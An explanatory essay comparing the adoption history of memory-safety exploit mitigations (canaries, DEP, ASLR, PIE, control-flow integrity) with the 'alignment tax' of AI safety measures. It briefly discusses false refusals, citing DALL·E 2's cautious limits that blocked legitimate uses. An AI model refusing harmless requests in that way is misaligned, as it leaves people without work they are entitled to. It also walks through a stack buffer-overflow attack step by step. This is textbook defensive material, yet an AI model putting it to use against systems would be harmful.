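# What the adoption history of exploit mitigations predicts about paying safety costs in AI systems

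## What exploit mitigations are, and what safety costs in AI are

An exploit mitigation makes a software flaw harder to attack without removing it. It is a change to a processor, an operating system or a compiler, the tool that turns source code into processor instructions. Engineers have been building mitigations since the 1990s, mostly against memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not. Some now run on almost every computer and phone. Others shipped but people switched them off, and a great many appeared only in research papers.

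Nearly all exploit mitigations have drawbacks, usually that they slow programs down or stop old ones from working. Safety costs in AI are similar. Filters, refusals, approval steps and delayed releases reduce speed, ability or convenience, and somebody has to decide how much of that is acceptable. Computer security has about thirty years of such decisions on record and AI has only a few, so the security record might help predict the AI decisions. Whether it does depends on why each mitigation was or wasn't adopted, and finding that out requires describing the drawbacks in both fields in the same terms.

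### One buffer overflow, step by step

A server program might ask for a user's name and copy the answer into a buffer, a 64-byte block of memory reserved for it, without checking the answer's length. The programming language C permits this, and several of its standard copying functions don't check the length either.

The buffer is on the stack, the region of memory where a running function keeps its working data. The function's return address, where the processor will continue once the function has finished, is stored just above the buffer. Copying fills memory upwards, so in the simplest layout on a 32-bit machine, bytes 65 to 68 of an over-long name overwrite the return address.

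So an attacker sends 68 bytes. The first 64 hold machine instructions that open a command prompt, and the last four hold the address of the buffer itself. Szekeres, Payer and colleagues (2013), in *SoK: Eternal War in Memory*, divide attacks of this kind into six steps, and different mitigations cut in at different ones:

1. The copying loop moves its pointer (a variable that holds a memory address) past the end of the buffer.
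2. The program writes through that pointer. Full memory safety, with a check on every access, ends the attack by this point.
3. The write replaces the return address. Some proposed measures protect stored code addresses against any such change.
4. The replacement has to be the right address. If the operating system puts the program's memory in random places, the attacker must guess.
5. The function finishes and the processor loads the false address. A check just before this moment can catch the change.
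6. The processor runs the attacker's instructions. If the operating system has marked the stack as data only, the processor raises an error instead.

If the server runs with administrator rights, the attacker now has them too.

Real attackers seldom know the distances this precisely, and they don't need to. *StackGuard* (Cowan, Pu and colleagues, 1998) describes the usual workarounds. The attacker repeats the wanted address several times around the return address's probable location, and puts a long run of do-nothing instructions before the attack code, so that a jump to anywhere in the run reaches that code.

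StackGuard, the mitigation that gave the paper its name, works at step 5. The compiler adds a few instructions to every function. These place a random number, called the "canary", between the buffer and the return address, and check it before the function returns. An overflow that reaches the return address must overwrite the canary first. If the number has changed, the program shuts itself down, and the company that runs the server has to deal with a crash instead of an intruder. The bug is still there, and the attacker can crash the server again.

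A mitigation also blocks only the kind of attack it was built for. On the Bugtraq security mailing list in 1997, Steve Bellovin recalled an early version of Unix in which the login program kept its "logged in" flag next to an input buffer. An overflow into that flag could let a stranger in without changing a return address. Cowan (1997) replied, agreeing that StackGuard protected only the return address, and said that it stopped most of the attacks for which scripts were available.

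### What a mitigation costs, and whom

Overhead is the extra time, memory or computing power that a measure uses, as a percentage of the amount used without it. A job that took 100 seconds and now takes 107 has an overhead of 7%. Overhead depends heavily on the job. A program that spends its time calculating shows a mitigation's full slowdown, while one that mostly waits for a disk or a network hides it. Szekeres and colleagues point out that some proposals with good published results do much worse on programs that calculate constantly. Some measures also double the memory a program needs, though for most applications memory matters far less than speed.

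Compatibility is whether existing programs keep working, unchanged, when a mitigation is on. Source compatibility means nobody has to edit a program's code to protect it. Binary compatibility means a protected program still works with unprotected libraries (ready-made components, often from another company). Modular support means engineers can protect one library at a time instead of rebuilding everything at once. Compatibility also requires avoiding false alarms, because a mitigation that occasionally crashes a healthy program is unusable on a working server, however many attacks it stops.

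Overhead and compatibility are separate costs, and a measure can do well on one and fail on the other. PointGuard, a later design from Cowan's group, kept every pointer in memory encrypted and decrypted it only when it was used, so an address that an attacker had written over a pointer would decrypt to garbage. It was fast, but programs sometimes treat the same bytes as a pointer in one place and an ordinary number in another. Programmers had also assumed that an empty pointer would read as zero, which it doesn't under encryption. Ordinary libraries and the operating system kernel couldn't use the encrypted pointers either. In *StackGuard: A Historical Perspective*, Cowan praises PointGuard's performance but gives these compatibility problems as the reason for abandoning it.

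The default is the setting that applies when nobody chooses. A measure is opt-in if it is off by default and opt-out if it is on. If programmers have to set a compiler option to get a protection, it reaches only the programs of people who know about it and take the trouble to turn it on. If the same protection is opt-out, everyone else's programs also get it, and its overhead, unless they turn it off.

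The decider chooses whether a measure is on, the payer bears its cost, and the beneficiary gets the protection. Someone who hardens a private laptop is all three. For the server above, the compiler's maintainers may be the deciders, the company that runs the server pays for the extra processor time, and the people whose records are stored there get much of the protection. A payer who gets none of the protection has a reason to do without the measure.

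### The "alignment tax"

In AI, a safety cost is whatever a safety measure takes away in computing power, model ability, user effort or time. Researchers mostly call this an "alignment tax" or "safety tax", where alignment means getting an AI system to try to do what people want of it. The definition on LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion takes place, includes developers' time, extra computation and lost performance as well as money. The entry describes two extremes. With no tax, nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned version. With the maximum tax, alignment destroys all of the system's usefulness, so the choice is between an unaligned system and no system.

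Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces the phrase to a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. In the talk, which Christiano later shared online in *AI alignment landscape* (2019), the tax is what is lost by insisting on alignment when a more competent but less aligned system is available. Christiano saw two ways to deal with the tax. Companies and governments can be willing to accept it, or researchers can reduce it.

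Yudkowsky had already estimated a cost of this kind in calendar time. Arbital's *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, a page from 2017, proposes that a careful project to build an advanced AI would take at least 50% longer than a corner-cutting one with the same ideas and computers, or two years longer, whichever is less. The support is mostly analogy and engineering common sense. The analogies include space probes, surgery and OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers accept slower work for the sake of security. Yudkowsky was therefore comparing AI safety to computer security by 2017, though he relied on his impression of how such projects go and had no measurements.

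### Leike's three taxes

Jan Leike, then working on alignment at OpenAI, provides the most useful breakdown for comparing the two fields. His *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022) separates performance taxes, development taxes and time-to-deployment taxes.

A performance tax is the ability a model loses at some task by being aligned. A development tax is the effort and money spent on aligning it, including researchers' time, computation, and pay for the people who rate the model's answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time between having a trained model and having one aligned enough to release. Leike gave rough figures for InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. The development tax was perhaps 5–20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop, and most of it would have been the same for a model ten times larger or smaller. The process took about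 nine months the first time and about three months by 2022, when there was data and code to reuse. Leike did not expect that saving to last, because more capable models would at some point need new methods.

The kind of race determines which of these matters most. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, earlier made a similar split into performance, cost and date, and imagined a contest in which the first system past some threshold takes everything. A project whose system is twice as capable at half the price, but arrives 100 days late, loses that contest. In a slow contest between many sellers, the delay would hardly matter, and price and quality would decide who wins.

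Performance taxes are hard to measure because nobody knows what three points on a benchmark are worth. Leike converted them into computation. When an aligned model scores lower on a task than the unaligned one, the tax is the percentage of extra computation it needs to match the unaligned model's score. The model uses this extra computation at inference, while it is answering, rather than in training. The tax is overhead in the same sense as the overhead of an exploit mitigation.

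If the model has to run twice on every task, with the better answer kept, computation doubles and the tax is 100%. Leike's second example is a model that needs four runs, but only on 10% of its tasks, and the post gives the tax as 4 × 10% = 40%. That is a slip. Out of 100 tasks, 90 take one run and 10 take four, which makes 130 runs where there used to be 100. By Leike's own definition the tax is 30%. The 40 is the whole bill for the hard tasks, including ten runs that the unaligned model needed anyway. (The same sum applied to the first example would give 200%.) For n runs on a fraction f of the tasks, the formula is

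T = f × (n − 1) × 100%.

The result is a blended overhead, the average across all work when a high-overhead measure applies to only part of it. This average can be low. For example, running 1% of tasks four times instead of once adds only 3% overall, if the tasks are similar in size and identifying the ones that need extra runs adds little overhead.

The conversion breaks down when no amount of computation can restore the lost ability. If a model refuses a harmless request every time, running it again doesn't help. Such a false refusal resembles a compatibility problem more than overhead, because something that should work no longer does. Leike's main market example is partly of this kind. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with cautious safety limits that blocked some legitimate uses. Two competitors, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, launched with fewer limits and spread more widely.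 Leike conceded that this was only a correlation, because the products differed in other ways.

Leike forecast that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market. Rivals would have roughly equal models, no one would be enforcing a common standard, and customers who reach a model over the internet can easily change supplier, so being 10% more expensive could lose a company many customers in the long run. The figure happens to match the rough ceiling on overhead that Szekeres and colleagues found for widely adopted mitigations, but they were summarising what had already spread, whereas Leike was guessing about a young market.

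Leike also limited the forecast to products that compete for customers. The calculation is very different for AI systems that do alignment research inside a laboratory. If that research would cost 1% of a new model's development budget before tax, a tax of 1,000% would raise it to 11%, which a developer might well pay. For commercial uses, *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* predicts that people will spend more on safety as AI moves into more critical work, but warns that markets can take a long time to adapt.

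A more basic objection is that the tax may be negative. *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) points to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method behind InstructGPT, in which people's ratings of answers steer the model. It made models less toxic and much more useful, and the major laboratories adopted it because of the gain in usefulness. Leike had also noted that human evaluators preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. One commenter on the 2024 post replied that this argument combines two parts of the training, rewarding helpful answers and discouraging harmful ones. If raters did only the first, the model would probably be no less capable, so the part that produces refusals still has its own cost. The commenter seems to be right for the purpose of predicting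 adoption. A company that has already paid for the training can keep the helpful part and drop the rest, so a prediction should use the cost of each separable measure, compared with the same system without it.

The same roles exist in AI, but more parties can fill them. A developer builds the model, a deployer puts it into a product or workplace, and a user works with it. Any of them may be the decider or the payer, and the beneficiary may be someone who has never used the system, such as the target of an attack that a model declined to help with. The same four questions therefore apply to a compiler option and a chatbot filter: what it cost, what it broke, who paid, and who decided.

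## Stack canaries, non-executable memory and address randomization

By 2014 only three kinds of exploit mitigation had spread to most computers: stack canaries, non-executable memory and address randomization (Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, 2014, in a magazine version of *SoK: Eternal War in Memory*). The versions that spread added almost no overhead, yet each mitigation took years to go from a working version to a default.

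### Stack canaries

Cowan and colleagues announced StackGuard on the Bugtraq list on December 18, 1997. Programmers didn't have to change their source code, protected programs worked with existing libraries, and the slowdown was modest, but hardly anyone adopted it. Cowan's group used it to build Immunix, a version of Red Hat Linux that remained a niche product, and the maintainers of GCC, the main free compiler, weren't interested. The OpenBSD developer miod suggests in *The story of Propolice* that one reason was that StackGuard's changes worked only on Intel-type processors.

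Hiroaki Etoh, a researcher at IBM in Japan, addressed that objection in his version, ProPolice (2000), by working in the part of the compiler that is the same for every processor. ProPolice also rearranged each function's variables so that an overflowing buffer couldn't reach the other variables. But it needed more than 2,000 lines of changes, compared with under 100 for StackGuard. GCC's developers now found the patch too intrusive and preferred to work on checking array bounds.

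OpenBSD was the first system to adopt ProPolice. Its developers had concentrated on removing bugs, but after a run of security holes in June 2002 they decided to make the remaining bugs harder to exploit as well. Theo de Raadt, the project's leader, insisted that ProPolice work on every processor family OpenBSD supported, including VAX minicomputers and a 25 MHz Hewlett-Packard workstation. Etoh and the OpenBSD developers spent about four months fixing the faults this exposed. On December 2, 2002 they turned ProPolice on by default, and the next morning miod reported that a calculator program no longer worked properly on one type of machine. Within a year OpenBSD also protected the kernel, the core of the operating system, although miod had refused to do so, writing that it would happen "over my dead, cold, body".

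A 2004 OpenBSD presentation reported that building the system took 1.3% longer on a kernel with every function protected, and that the developers had found and fixed at least 26 bugs in ProPolice itself. The slowdown was small, and most of the burden was engineers' time, which OpenBSD, a volunteer project, put in before the large companies did.

isopenbsdsecu.re's *Stack cookies and RETGUARD*, a page by a critic of OpenBSD, dates the rest of the spread. Microsoft added canaries to its compiler in 2002 and used them throughout Windows XP Service Pack 2 in August 2004. Richard Henderson of Red Hat wrote a version for GCC in 2005, openSUSE turned it on in 2006, and every Linux distribution now has canaries on by default.

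Microsoft kept the overhead down by protecting only functions that looked vulnerable. Cevik (2012), in *Memory Corruption Mitigations and Their Implementation Progress in Third-Party Windows Applications*, lists the compiler's rules. One is that a function gets a canary if it has an array of more than four bytes and more than two elements, unless the elements are pointers. Such rules can miss vulnerable functions. In 2007 attackers exploited a flaw in how Windows handled animated cursors, in a file that Microsoft had compiled with the canary option on. Microsoft then added a setting that protects more functions.

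### Non-executable memory

An operating system divides memory into pages, small blocks each with their own permissions. With non-executable memory, the processor won't run instructions from a page the program can write to, which blocks the last step of the buffer overflow attack.

Most types of processor could enforce this directly, but the 32-bit Intel design used in ordinary PCs couldn't do so for individual pages. In 2000 the developers of PaX, a set of security patches for Linux, found a way to imitate it in software. Their first method made the processor hand control to the operating system whenever the program touched data on a page that the processor hadn't recently looked up. The slowdown depended heavily on the chip. A contributor to grsecurity's *PaX* mailing-list discussion guessed at "maybe a 100x slowdown" on a Pentium 4, and doubted that anyone had measured it precisely. A second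 method, from 2002, avoided these interruptions but split the program's address space in half, with one half for data and the other for instructions.

Then AMD, followed by Intel, added one bit to the processor's record of each page to mark whether the page may contain instructions. Moving the check from software to the processor cut the overhead from a level that may have made the protection unusable to about zero.

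Microsoft introduced non-executable memory as Data Execution Prevention (DEP) in Windows XP Service Pack 2. The developers of PaX wrote on their website that Microsoft was "four years late and relying on special CPU support".

DEP still caused compatibility problems, because some programs write instructions into memory while they run and then execute them, as web browsers do to speed up JavaScript. Microsoft therefore gave DEP four settings: opt-in, opt-out, always on and always off. Desktop versions of Windows used opt-in, so a program got DEP only if its maker had declared it compatible. Server versions used opt-out. A reader of the security news site Krebs on Security described trying to override the desktop setting on Windows XP and having DEP shut down Word 2002 and Internet Explorer 6 at startup for years, until Microsoft updated them. Even OpenBSD, which began separating writable from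 executable memory in 2003, didn't strictly enforce the separation until version 6.0 in 2016, and then with an exemption for programs that need it.

### Address randomization

Attackers responded to non-executable memory by using instructions already in the program's memory. Every C program has access to a standard library, which includes a function for running system commands. An attacker who overwrites the return address with the address of that function doesn't need to inject any instructions. Later attacks chained together short fragments of existing code.

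These attacks depend on knowing where the code is. Address space layout randomization (ASLR) loads the stack, the libraries and other regions of memory at random positions, so an attacker has to guess, and a wrong guess usually crashes the program. A correct guess is less likely when there are more possible positions. Cevik reports that Windows gave programs and libraries 8 bits of randomness, or 256 positions, and chose new ones only when the computer restarted. An attacker may be able to bypass ASLR if even one component is at a fixed position, or if a second bug reveals an address.

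The PaX developers introduced ASLR in July 2001. *20 Years of PaX*, the slides from a 2012 SSTIC conference talk, describes ASLR as a stopgap. OpenBSD enabled it by default in version 3.4, in November 2003, and Microsoft followed with Windows Vista in 2007.

ASLR and DEP each block a way around the other. An attacker can get around ASLR alone by filling memory with copies of the attack code and jumping almost anywhere, and around DEP alone by using existing code at known addresses. Microsoft's *On the effectiveness of DEP and ASLR* (2010) judged the pair very effective against the attacks then in circulation, and said both were meant to make attacks more expensive to develop. Attackers had already bypassed the combination in browsers and third-party programs, but Microsoft knew of no remote attack that had done so against the services built into Windows.

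### The 2013 survey and the 10% rule

Szekeres and colleagues wanted to know why so few other mitigations had spread. They compared proposals on protection, overhead and compatibility. Their summary has these figures, here in order of average overhead:

| Measure | Average / maximum overhead | In use? | Compatibility problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only program code | 0% / 0% | Yes | Programs that generate code |
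| Non-executable data | 0% / 0% | Yes | Programs that generate code |
| ASLR, main program not moved | 0% / 0% | Yes | Needs relocatable code |
| Stack canaries | 0% / 5% | Yes | None |
| Shadow stack (second copy of return addresses) | 5% / 12% | No | Error handling |
| ASLR, main program moved too (32-bit) | 10% / 26% | No | Needs relocatable code |
| Write Integrity Testing | 10% / 25% | No | Libraries, separate building |
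| Data space randomization | 15% / 30% | No | Libraries, separate building |
| Control-flow integrity | 16% / 45% | No | Libraries, separate building |
| Control-flow integrity with shadow stack | 21% / 56% | No | Libraries, separate building |
| Baggy Bounds Checking | 60% / 127% | No | None |
| SoftBound (bounds checks) | 67% / 150% | No | Libraries |
| Data-flow integrity | 104% / 155% | No | Libraries, separate building |
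| SoftBound with CETS (full memory safety) | 116% / 300% | No | Libraries |

Szekeres and colleagues conclude from the comparison that measures with an overhead above roughly 10% tend not to gain wide adoption. They add that some people put the limit at 5%, as Microsoft did in the rules of the BlueHat Prize, a contest for new defences. But when discussing the table, they write that "only solutions with negligible overhead are adopted in practice", which is a much stricter limit.

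The stricter statement fits the table better. All four measures in use have an average overhead of about 0%, and the worst case among them is 5%. Nothing in use averages from 1% to 10%, and the shadow stack, at 5%, wasn't in use. The 10% figure is therefore an upper limit, not a level of overhead that software makers had agreed to accept for security. The table offers no precedent for adopting a measure with 8% overhead.

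It is harder to say how high the ceiling was. Most of the figures come from each measure's developers, who used different machines and test programs. The 5% for the shadow stack comes from a simple version that Szekeres and colleagues wrote to estimate the overhead, so it isn't evidence that anyone rejected a finished product with that overhead.

Compatibility is a bigger complication. Nine of the ten unused measures had compatibility problems as well as overhead, and the exception, Baggy Bounds Checking, had 60% overhead. The paper describes the overhead of control-flow integrity and Write Integrity Testing as low, and attributes their failure to spread to compatibility problems. But three of the four measures in use also had compatibility problems. The table alone can't separate the effects of overhead and compatibility. A better test would be to follow one measure whose overhead fell but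 which otherwise stayed the same.

### Position-independent programs

Linux provides something close to that test. Early Linux ASLR moved the stack and the libraries but left the main program at a fixed address, because most programs could run only at the address they were built for. To move the main program too, the distribution has to compile it as a position-independent executable (PIE), which can run at any address.

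This slowed programs considerably on 32-bit PCs. Their processors have eight registers, the small storage slots in which they do calculations, and only six or seven are free for a program's own values. A PIE program needs one of these to keep track of where it is in memory, so the processor has to move values in and out of memory more often.

In *Too much PIE is bad for performance* (2012), Mathias Payer ran 19 standard test programs with and without PIE on the same machine. PIE slowed them by 10% on average. Four programs slowed by less than 2% and seven by more than 10%. The Perl test went from 369 seconds to 463. Ubuntu's security team had put the penalty at 5–10%, and Ubuntu 11.10 used PIE for only 27 programs.

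The 64-bit version of the same processor family has 16 registers, and its instructions can address memory relative to their own position, so PIE no longer has to reserve a register. In a quick test with smaller inputs, Payer found an average overhead of 3.6% (2.3% as a geometric mean, which gives less weight to the worst cases).

Linux developers made the same distinction. On an Arch Linux mailing list, Allan (2012) cited a 5–10% slowdown on 32-bit machines and suggested enabling PIE manually for exposed programs such as browsers and web servers, but said it could become the default on 64-bit. Fedora required PIE for a short list of programs and left the decision on the rest to the volunteers who packaged them. Red Hat's *Position Independent Executables (PIE)* describes the subject as controversial at Fedora, with most arguments about security versus speed. In January 2015, Fedora's developers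 debated a proposal to use PIE for everything. Jelinek (2015), in *F22 System Wide Change*, quotes another developer, Miloslav Trmač, who was by then "quite convinced" about 64-bit machines but torn on 32-bit between rejecting a 10% overhead and accepting it so that the defaults would match.

In a September 2017 update to *The PIE is not exactly a lie…*, Flameeyes (2009) reported that Arch Linux was building everything as PIE, and that most other distributions that ship ready-made programs probably were too. PIE had failed to become a default when it slowed programs by about 10%, and succeeded when the slowdown was about 2–4%. These figures locate the ceiling on acceptable slowdown better than the survey does, and suggest that "negligible" can mean a few percent on demanding tests.

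The comparison is imperfect because PIE became more useful as its overhead fell. A 32-bit address space is small enough for attackers to guess positions by brute force, and a 64-bit one is far larger. Flameeyes also attributes the change partly to improvements to ASLR in the standard Linux kernel.

Many users may also have had this slowdown already, because shared libraries have to be position-independent with or without PIE. A contributor to the oss-sec mailing list pointed out that real programs do much of their work in these libraries. The compression tool bzip2, for instance, normally leaves the compressing to a library. That may be why an earlier study found no slowdown for bzip2, while Payer, using a benchmark version, measured 17%. For programs like this, PIE would have added almost no slowdown, even on old machines.

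Low overhead didn't lead to quick adoption either. Payer's 64-bit figures were available in June 2012, but Fedora was still debating whether to enable PIE by default two and a half years later. OpenBSD, which needed only its own project's decision, enabled it on seven hardware platforms in August 2012.

### What opt-in did on Windows

Linux distributions compile most of the software they ship, so they can change a default for thousands of programs at once. Microsoft can do that only for its own programs. For other programs on desktop Windows, DEP and ASLR depended on the developer setting the right options.

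In July 2010 the Danish security company Secunia examined 16 popular third-party Windows programs and found that half used neither DEP nor ASLR, according to Krebs on Security's *Top Apps Largely Forgo Windows Security Protections* (2010). The eight were Apple QuickTime, Foxit Reader, Google Picasa, Java, OpenOffice, RealPlayer, VLC and Winamp. By then DEP had been available for almost six years. A month later Krebs on Security reported that most Windows antivirus and security products didn't use the two protections either.

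The effect on speed doesn't explain why many programs lacked DEP and ASLR. TaoSecurity's *Secunia Survey of DEP and ASLR* (2010) reproduces Secunia's conclusion that support was "usually trivial to implement" but that many developers had overlooked it. Those who tried often made mistakes. To get DEP on Windows XP, a program had to call an additional function, which confused almost every company. Firefox was marked as compatible in June 2008 but didn't call the function until July 2009. Nearly all the companies also got ASLR wrong. Firefox 3.6.3 still had ten components set to load at a fixed address.

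Secunia's security chief, Thomas Kristensen, told reporters it was "difficult to answer" why companies hadn't used the protections, according to iTnews' *Third-party apps failing to use Windows security features*. Brian Krebs of Krebs on Security asked the makers of all eight programs, and none defended the omission. In a comment on TaoSecurity, one developer said the company had left out DEP and ASLR because they interfered with its copy-protection software.

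The companies had little to lose by waiting, because they would have done the work while their users got most of the protection. Some of the harm also fell on other software. A browser that supported ASLR correctly could still be exposed by a plug-in that always loaded at the same address. In Microsoft's survey of 41 popular programs, 70% of browser plug-ins didn't use ASLR, according to Dark Reading's *Most Windows Applications Use Microsoft's DEP*.

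Bad publicity seems to have helped adoption. VLC's makers said their newest version already used both protections, Foxit promised them for its next major release, and Google said it planned to add them. A commenter on the Krebs article who was working on Firefox said that patches for the browser's fixed-address components had been added the night before.

Cevik's thesis shows the effect of defaults on a larger scale. In 2012, Cevik inspected about 7,000 program files from 45 popular Windows applications. Microsoft's compiler tools had turned on canaries and a related protection for error handlers by default for years, and 93% of the relevant files had canaries and 91% had the error-handler protection. ASLR and DEP, which had become compiler defaults more recently, reached 76% and 65%. Two of the 45 applications used a newer protection for error handlers, which companies had to switch on in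 the Windows settings database.

The last measure dated only from 2008, which explains part of that gap. A pointer-encoding feature was an exception. Although it needs extra function calls, 77% of files used it, which surprised Cevik. The effect of the default is clearer in a comparison of two versions of the same compiler. Canaries were present in one of the nine files that companies had built with the 2002 version and in 222 of the 234 built with the 2003 version. However, nine files is a small sample, and Cevik is inconsistent about when the default changed. The main text says canaries became the default in the 2003 version, but an appendix puts the change one version earlier.

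Even where the overall figures were good, coverage had gaps, and only four of the 45 applications had canaries in all their files. Three quarters of the applications included components from more than one company, so the maker of the finished product didn't fully control how every part was built.

For applications whose makers hadn't enabled these protections, Microsoft offered the Enhanced Mitigation Experience Toolkit (EMET), a free program that could force some of them onto the software without rebuilding it. Cevik recommended it to home users and administrators as a last resort for critical applications. EMET moved the decision from the software's maker to the person running the computer, who would benefit from the protection. But EMET was also opt-in, so someone had to install it and choose which programs to protect.

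Administrators who had installed a protection could also fail to enable it fully. Another commenter on TaoSecurity recalled advising an organisation on a stack protection feature from Hewlett-Packard. The plan was to run it in warning-only mode for about nine months, fix whatever triggered warnings, and then start blocking. Everyone agreed, and the organisation turned on the warnings but forgot the remaining steps. Microsoft later built EMET's protections into Windows.

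## Control-flow integrity: twenty years from paper to partial use

Position-independent programs became a default after their slowdown fell. The slowdown from control-flow integrity (CFI) fell too, to a few percent at most in Google's Chrome browser, but the compatibility problems remained. Before each computed jump, a program with CFI checks whether the source code allows the destination. This can stop the buffer overflow attack at step 5 and many attacks that never touch a return address. Researchers published the idea in 2005. By the early 2020s, almost all of Windows had a loose version of the check, most Android files had none, and Debian and Ubuntu had hardly begun to use it.

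### A sorting example

Most jumps in a program go to a fixed address, which an attacker can't change if the program's code is read-only. The vulnerable jumps are indirect calls, where the program reads a function's address from memory, and returns, where it reads the return address from the stack.

*Control-Flow Integrity* (Abadi, Budiu and colleagues, 2005) describes a program that calls a general-purpose `sort` function twice, once with the address of the comparison function `lt` (less than) and once with the address of `gt` (greater than). To compare two items, `sort` makes an indirect call to the address it received. An attacker who overwrites that address might get `sort` to call a function that runs system commands.

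To prevent this, CFI puts the label 17 at the start of `lt` and `gt`, and `sort` checks that the destination has that label before each of these calls. If it doesn't, the program shuts down. Returns are checked the same way. Both comparison functions must return to a point in `sort` labeled 23, and `sort` must return to a point labeled 55. The program calls `sort` from two places, and both return points are labeled 55, so the check would accept a return to either one, even the wrong one.

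Assigning the 17s requires analyzing the whole program to list every function whose address could reach `sort`. Suppose one company ships `sort` in a library, and another company later writes a program with its own comparison function, `by_date`. The first company couldn't have put `by_date` on its list. If the second company compiled without CFI, `by_date` has no label, and the library's check shuts down an uncompromised program the first time it sorts anything. The same thing happens if both companies use CFI but number their labels separately.

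Burow, Carr and colleagues (2016), in a survey also called *Control-Flow Integrity*, mention two ways around this. The build tools can do the analysis when they link all the parts together, or the program can combine the parts' lists while it runs. A simpler way is to give the same label to every function that the program might call indirectly. The labels then match across separately built parts, but an attacker can redirect `sort` to any function on a much longer list.

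### Early costs

Abadi and colleagues built a tool that added CFI to compiled Windows programs without needing their source code. The overhead on 11 standard test programs ranged from zero to 45% and averaged 16%. They examined well-known attacks by hand and concluded that CFI would have stopped all except Nimda and similar attacks, which got a program to launch a command prompt by a route that its code allowed. Their tool already used the simple labelling for calls, so an indirect call could reach any function whose address the program used somewhere.

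Write Integrity Testing (WIT), from Microsoft Research, gave more protection with less overhead. *Preventing memory error exploits with WIT* (Akritidis, Cadar and colleagues, 2008) describes a system that assigns a "colour" to each object in memory and to each instruction that writes to memory. The program checks that the two colours match before any write that might be unsafe. Indirect calls get a similar check. WIT slowed one set of test programs by 10% on average and another by 4%, and used about 13% more memory. It reduced peak throughput on a busy web server by 4.8%.

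The precise form of WIT would also have required a separate copy of the standard C library for every program, with colours that matched the program's. Akritidis and colleagues therefore made a less precise variant for libraries, in which all the unsafe objects that the library created shared one colour.

Szekeres and colleagues blamed such problems, more than speed, for keeping both measures out of use. They noted that CFI worked well for some operating system kernels and for hypervisors (the software that runs virtual machines), where the developers link every part into one program, but that nobody had deployed it for applications that load shared libraries. This is reasonable evidence, but a 16% overhead might have prevented adoption anyway. WIT's overhead was lower, but WIT was a research prototype whose compiler couldn't yet handle three of the standard test programs. The explanation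 got a better test once production compilers could add CFI with little overhead.

### The versions that shipped

Microsoft chose the loose check. Its Control Flow Guard keeps one map of valid destinations for each running program and lets an indirect call go to any function on the map. Each separately built component supplies its own list, as Microsoft's *What to do when you have a crash* (2025) explains, so nobody has to analyse the whole program. Protected and unprotected components can run together, though Microsoft's *Control Flow Guard for platform security* warns that this can leave gaps.

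On 64-bit Windows, the map takes up 2 terabytes of address space (a range of addresses, nearly all with no physical memory behind them). That would have been a quarter of the address space a Windows 8 program had. Microsoft expanded the space to 128 terabytes in Windows 8.1, according to Ionescu's *How Control Flow Guard Drastically Caused Windows 8.1 Address Space*. Control Flow Guard was dormant in the first releases of 8.1, and Microsoft activated it in a November update and in Windows 10. It is opt-in for other companies' programs because Microsoft leaves the compiler option off by default.

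Google used a stricter check. A Google-led team built CFI into the GCC and LLVM compilers, and Tice, Roeder and colleagues, in *Enforcing Forward-Edge Control-Flow Integrity in GCC & LLVM*, described all earlier versions as research prototypes. In Clang, LLVM's compiler for C and C++, an indirect call may go only to a function with the expected signature, meaning the types of its inputs and its result. Trail of Bits' *Let's talk about CFI* (2016) compared the two designs with small test programs:

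| Destination of the indirect call | Control Flow Guard | Clang |
|---|---|---|
| The intended function | Allowed | Allowed |
| A wrong function with the same signature | Allowed | Allowed |
| A wrong function with a different signature | Allowed | Blocked |
| An address where no function starts | Blocked | Blocked |

Clang's check slowed Chromium, the open-source version of Chrome, by less than 1% on a browser benchmark, according to LLVM's *Clang 3.7 documentation*. Building the browser with the check was harder. Chromium's *Intent to Implement* estimated that the program file would grow by 7–9% and that linking would take three to four times as long. The developers reversed one attempt to turn CFI on because linking took more than an hour on a test machine. They also gave up on the sixth attempt, and planned to reduce the memory and processor time needed for linking before trying again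 in early 2016.

Chromium's developers succeeded by splitting the work into steps. They started with virtual calls, which C++ programs make through an object's table of functions. *Launch CFI for virtual calls on Linux x86-64* reports that they expected the checks to slow some benchmarks by up to 3.5%, partly offset by an earlier optimisation that had made the browser faster. Chrome for Linux has had these checks since version 54 and checks on other indirect calls since version 68, according to Chromium's *Control Flow Integrity*.

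Google could do this because it builds nearly all of Chrome itself. LLVM's *Control Flow Integrity* required developers to compile all the relevant code with the check turned on and link it into a single program. Clang can also check calls between separately built libraries, and Android uses this option, but LLVM still described it as experimental in 2025.

Next, in October 2018, Google's Pixel 3 phone became the first Android device with CFI in the kernel (Tolvanen, 2018, *Control Flow Integrity in the Android kernel*). C compilers let programmers call a function through a pointer of the wrong type, which is usually harmless, but Clang's check treats such a call as an attack. Google found several of these mismatches even in the core Linux kernel, according to an extract that Corbet (2018) posted on the news site LWN.

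### Shadow stacks

A shadow stack is a second copy of the return addresses, which the program or processor compares with the first copy at each return. It is stricter than labels because it allows each return only one destination. It also requires no analysis of the program, which avoids the main difficulty with libraries, but unusual returns, such as those in error handling, need special treatment.

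Shadow stacks were hard to implement safely in software. LLVM removed its version for x86-64 processors because an attacker could change a return address after it was checked but before it was used, and a fix would have slowed returns too much. Microsoft dropped its version, Return Flow Guard, after its internal attack team found problems, according to *Out Of Control*, McGarr's 2025 talk at the Black Hat security conference.

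Abadi and colleagues wrote in 2005 that processor support for CFI was unrealistic in the near future, and Szekeres and colleagues still ruled out new hardware in 2013. Intel and AMD later built shadow stacks into their processors. Windows 10 added support for them in ordinary programs with version 1903, in 2019, and Windows 11 added it for the kernel with version 22H2. Moving the check into the processor had also made non-executable memory practical, and in both cases software makers had to wait years for the chips.

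### Adoption in Android, Debian and Ubuntu

Clang and GCC, the main compilers for Android and Linux, don't mark a file as having CFI, so detecting it means looking for the checks in the file's machine code. For *Twenty years later*, Houy and Bartel wrote a tool that does this. It searches for the typical pattern, a comparison followed by either the call or a deliberate crash, and for the functions that handle checks between libraries. They ran it on about 610,000 program files from 102 system images (complete copies of an operating system), half of them Android and half Debian or Ubuntu.

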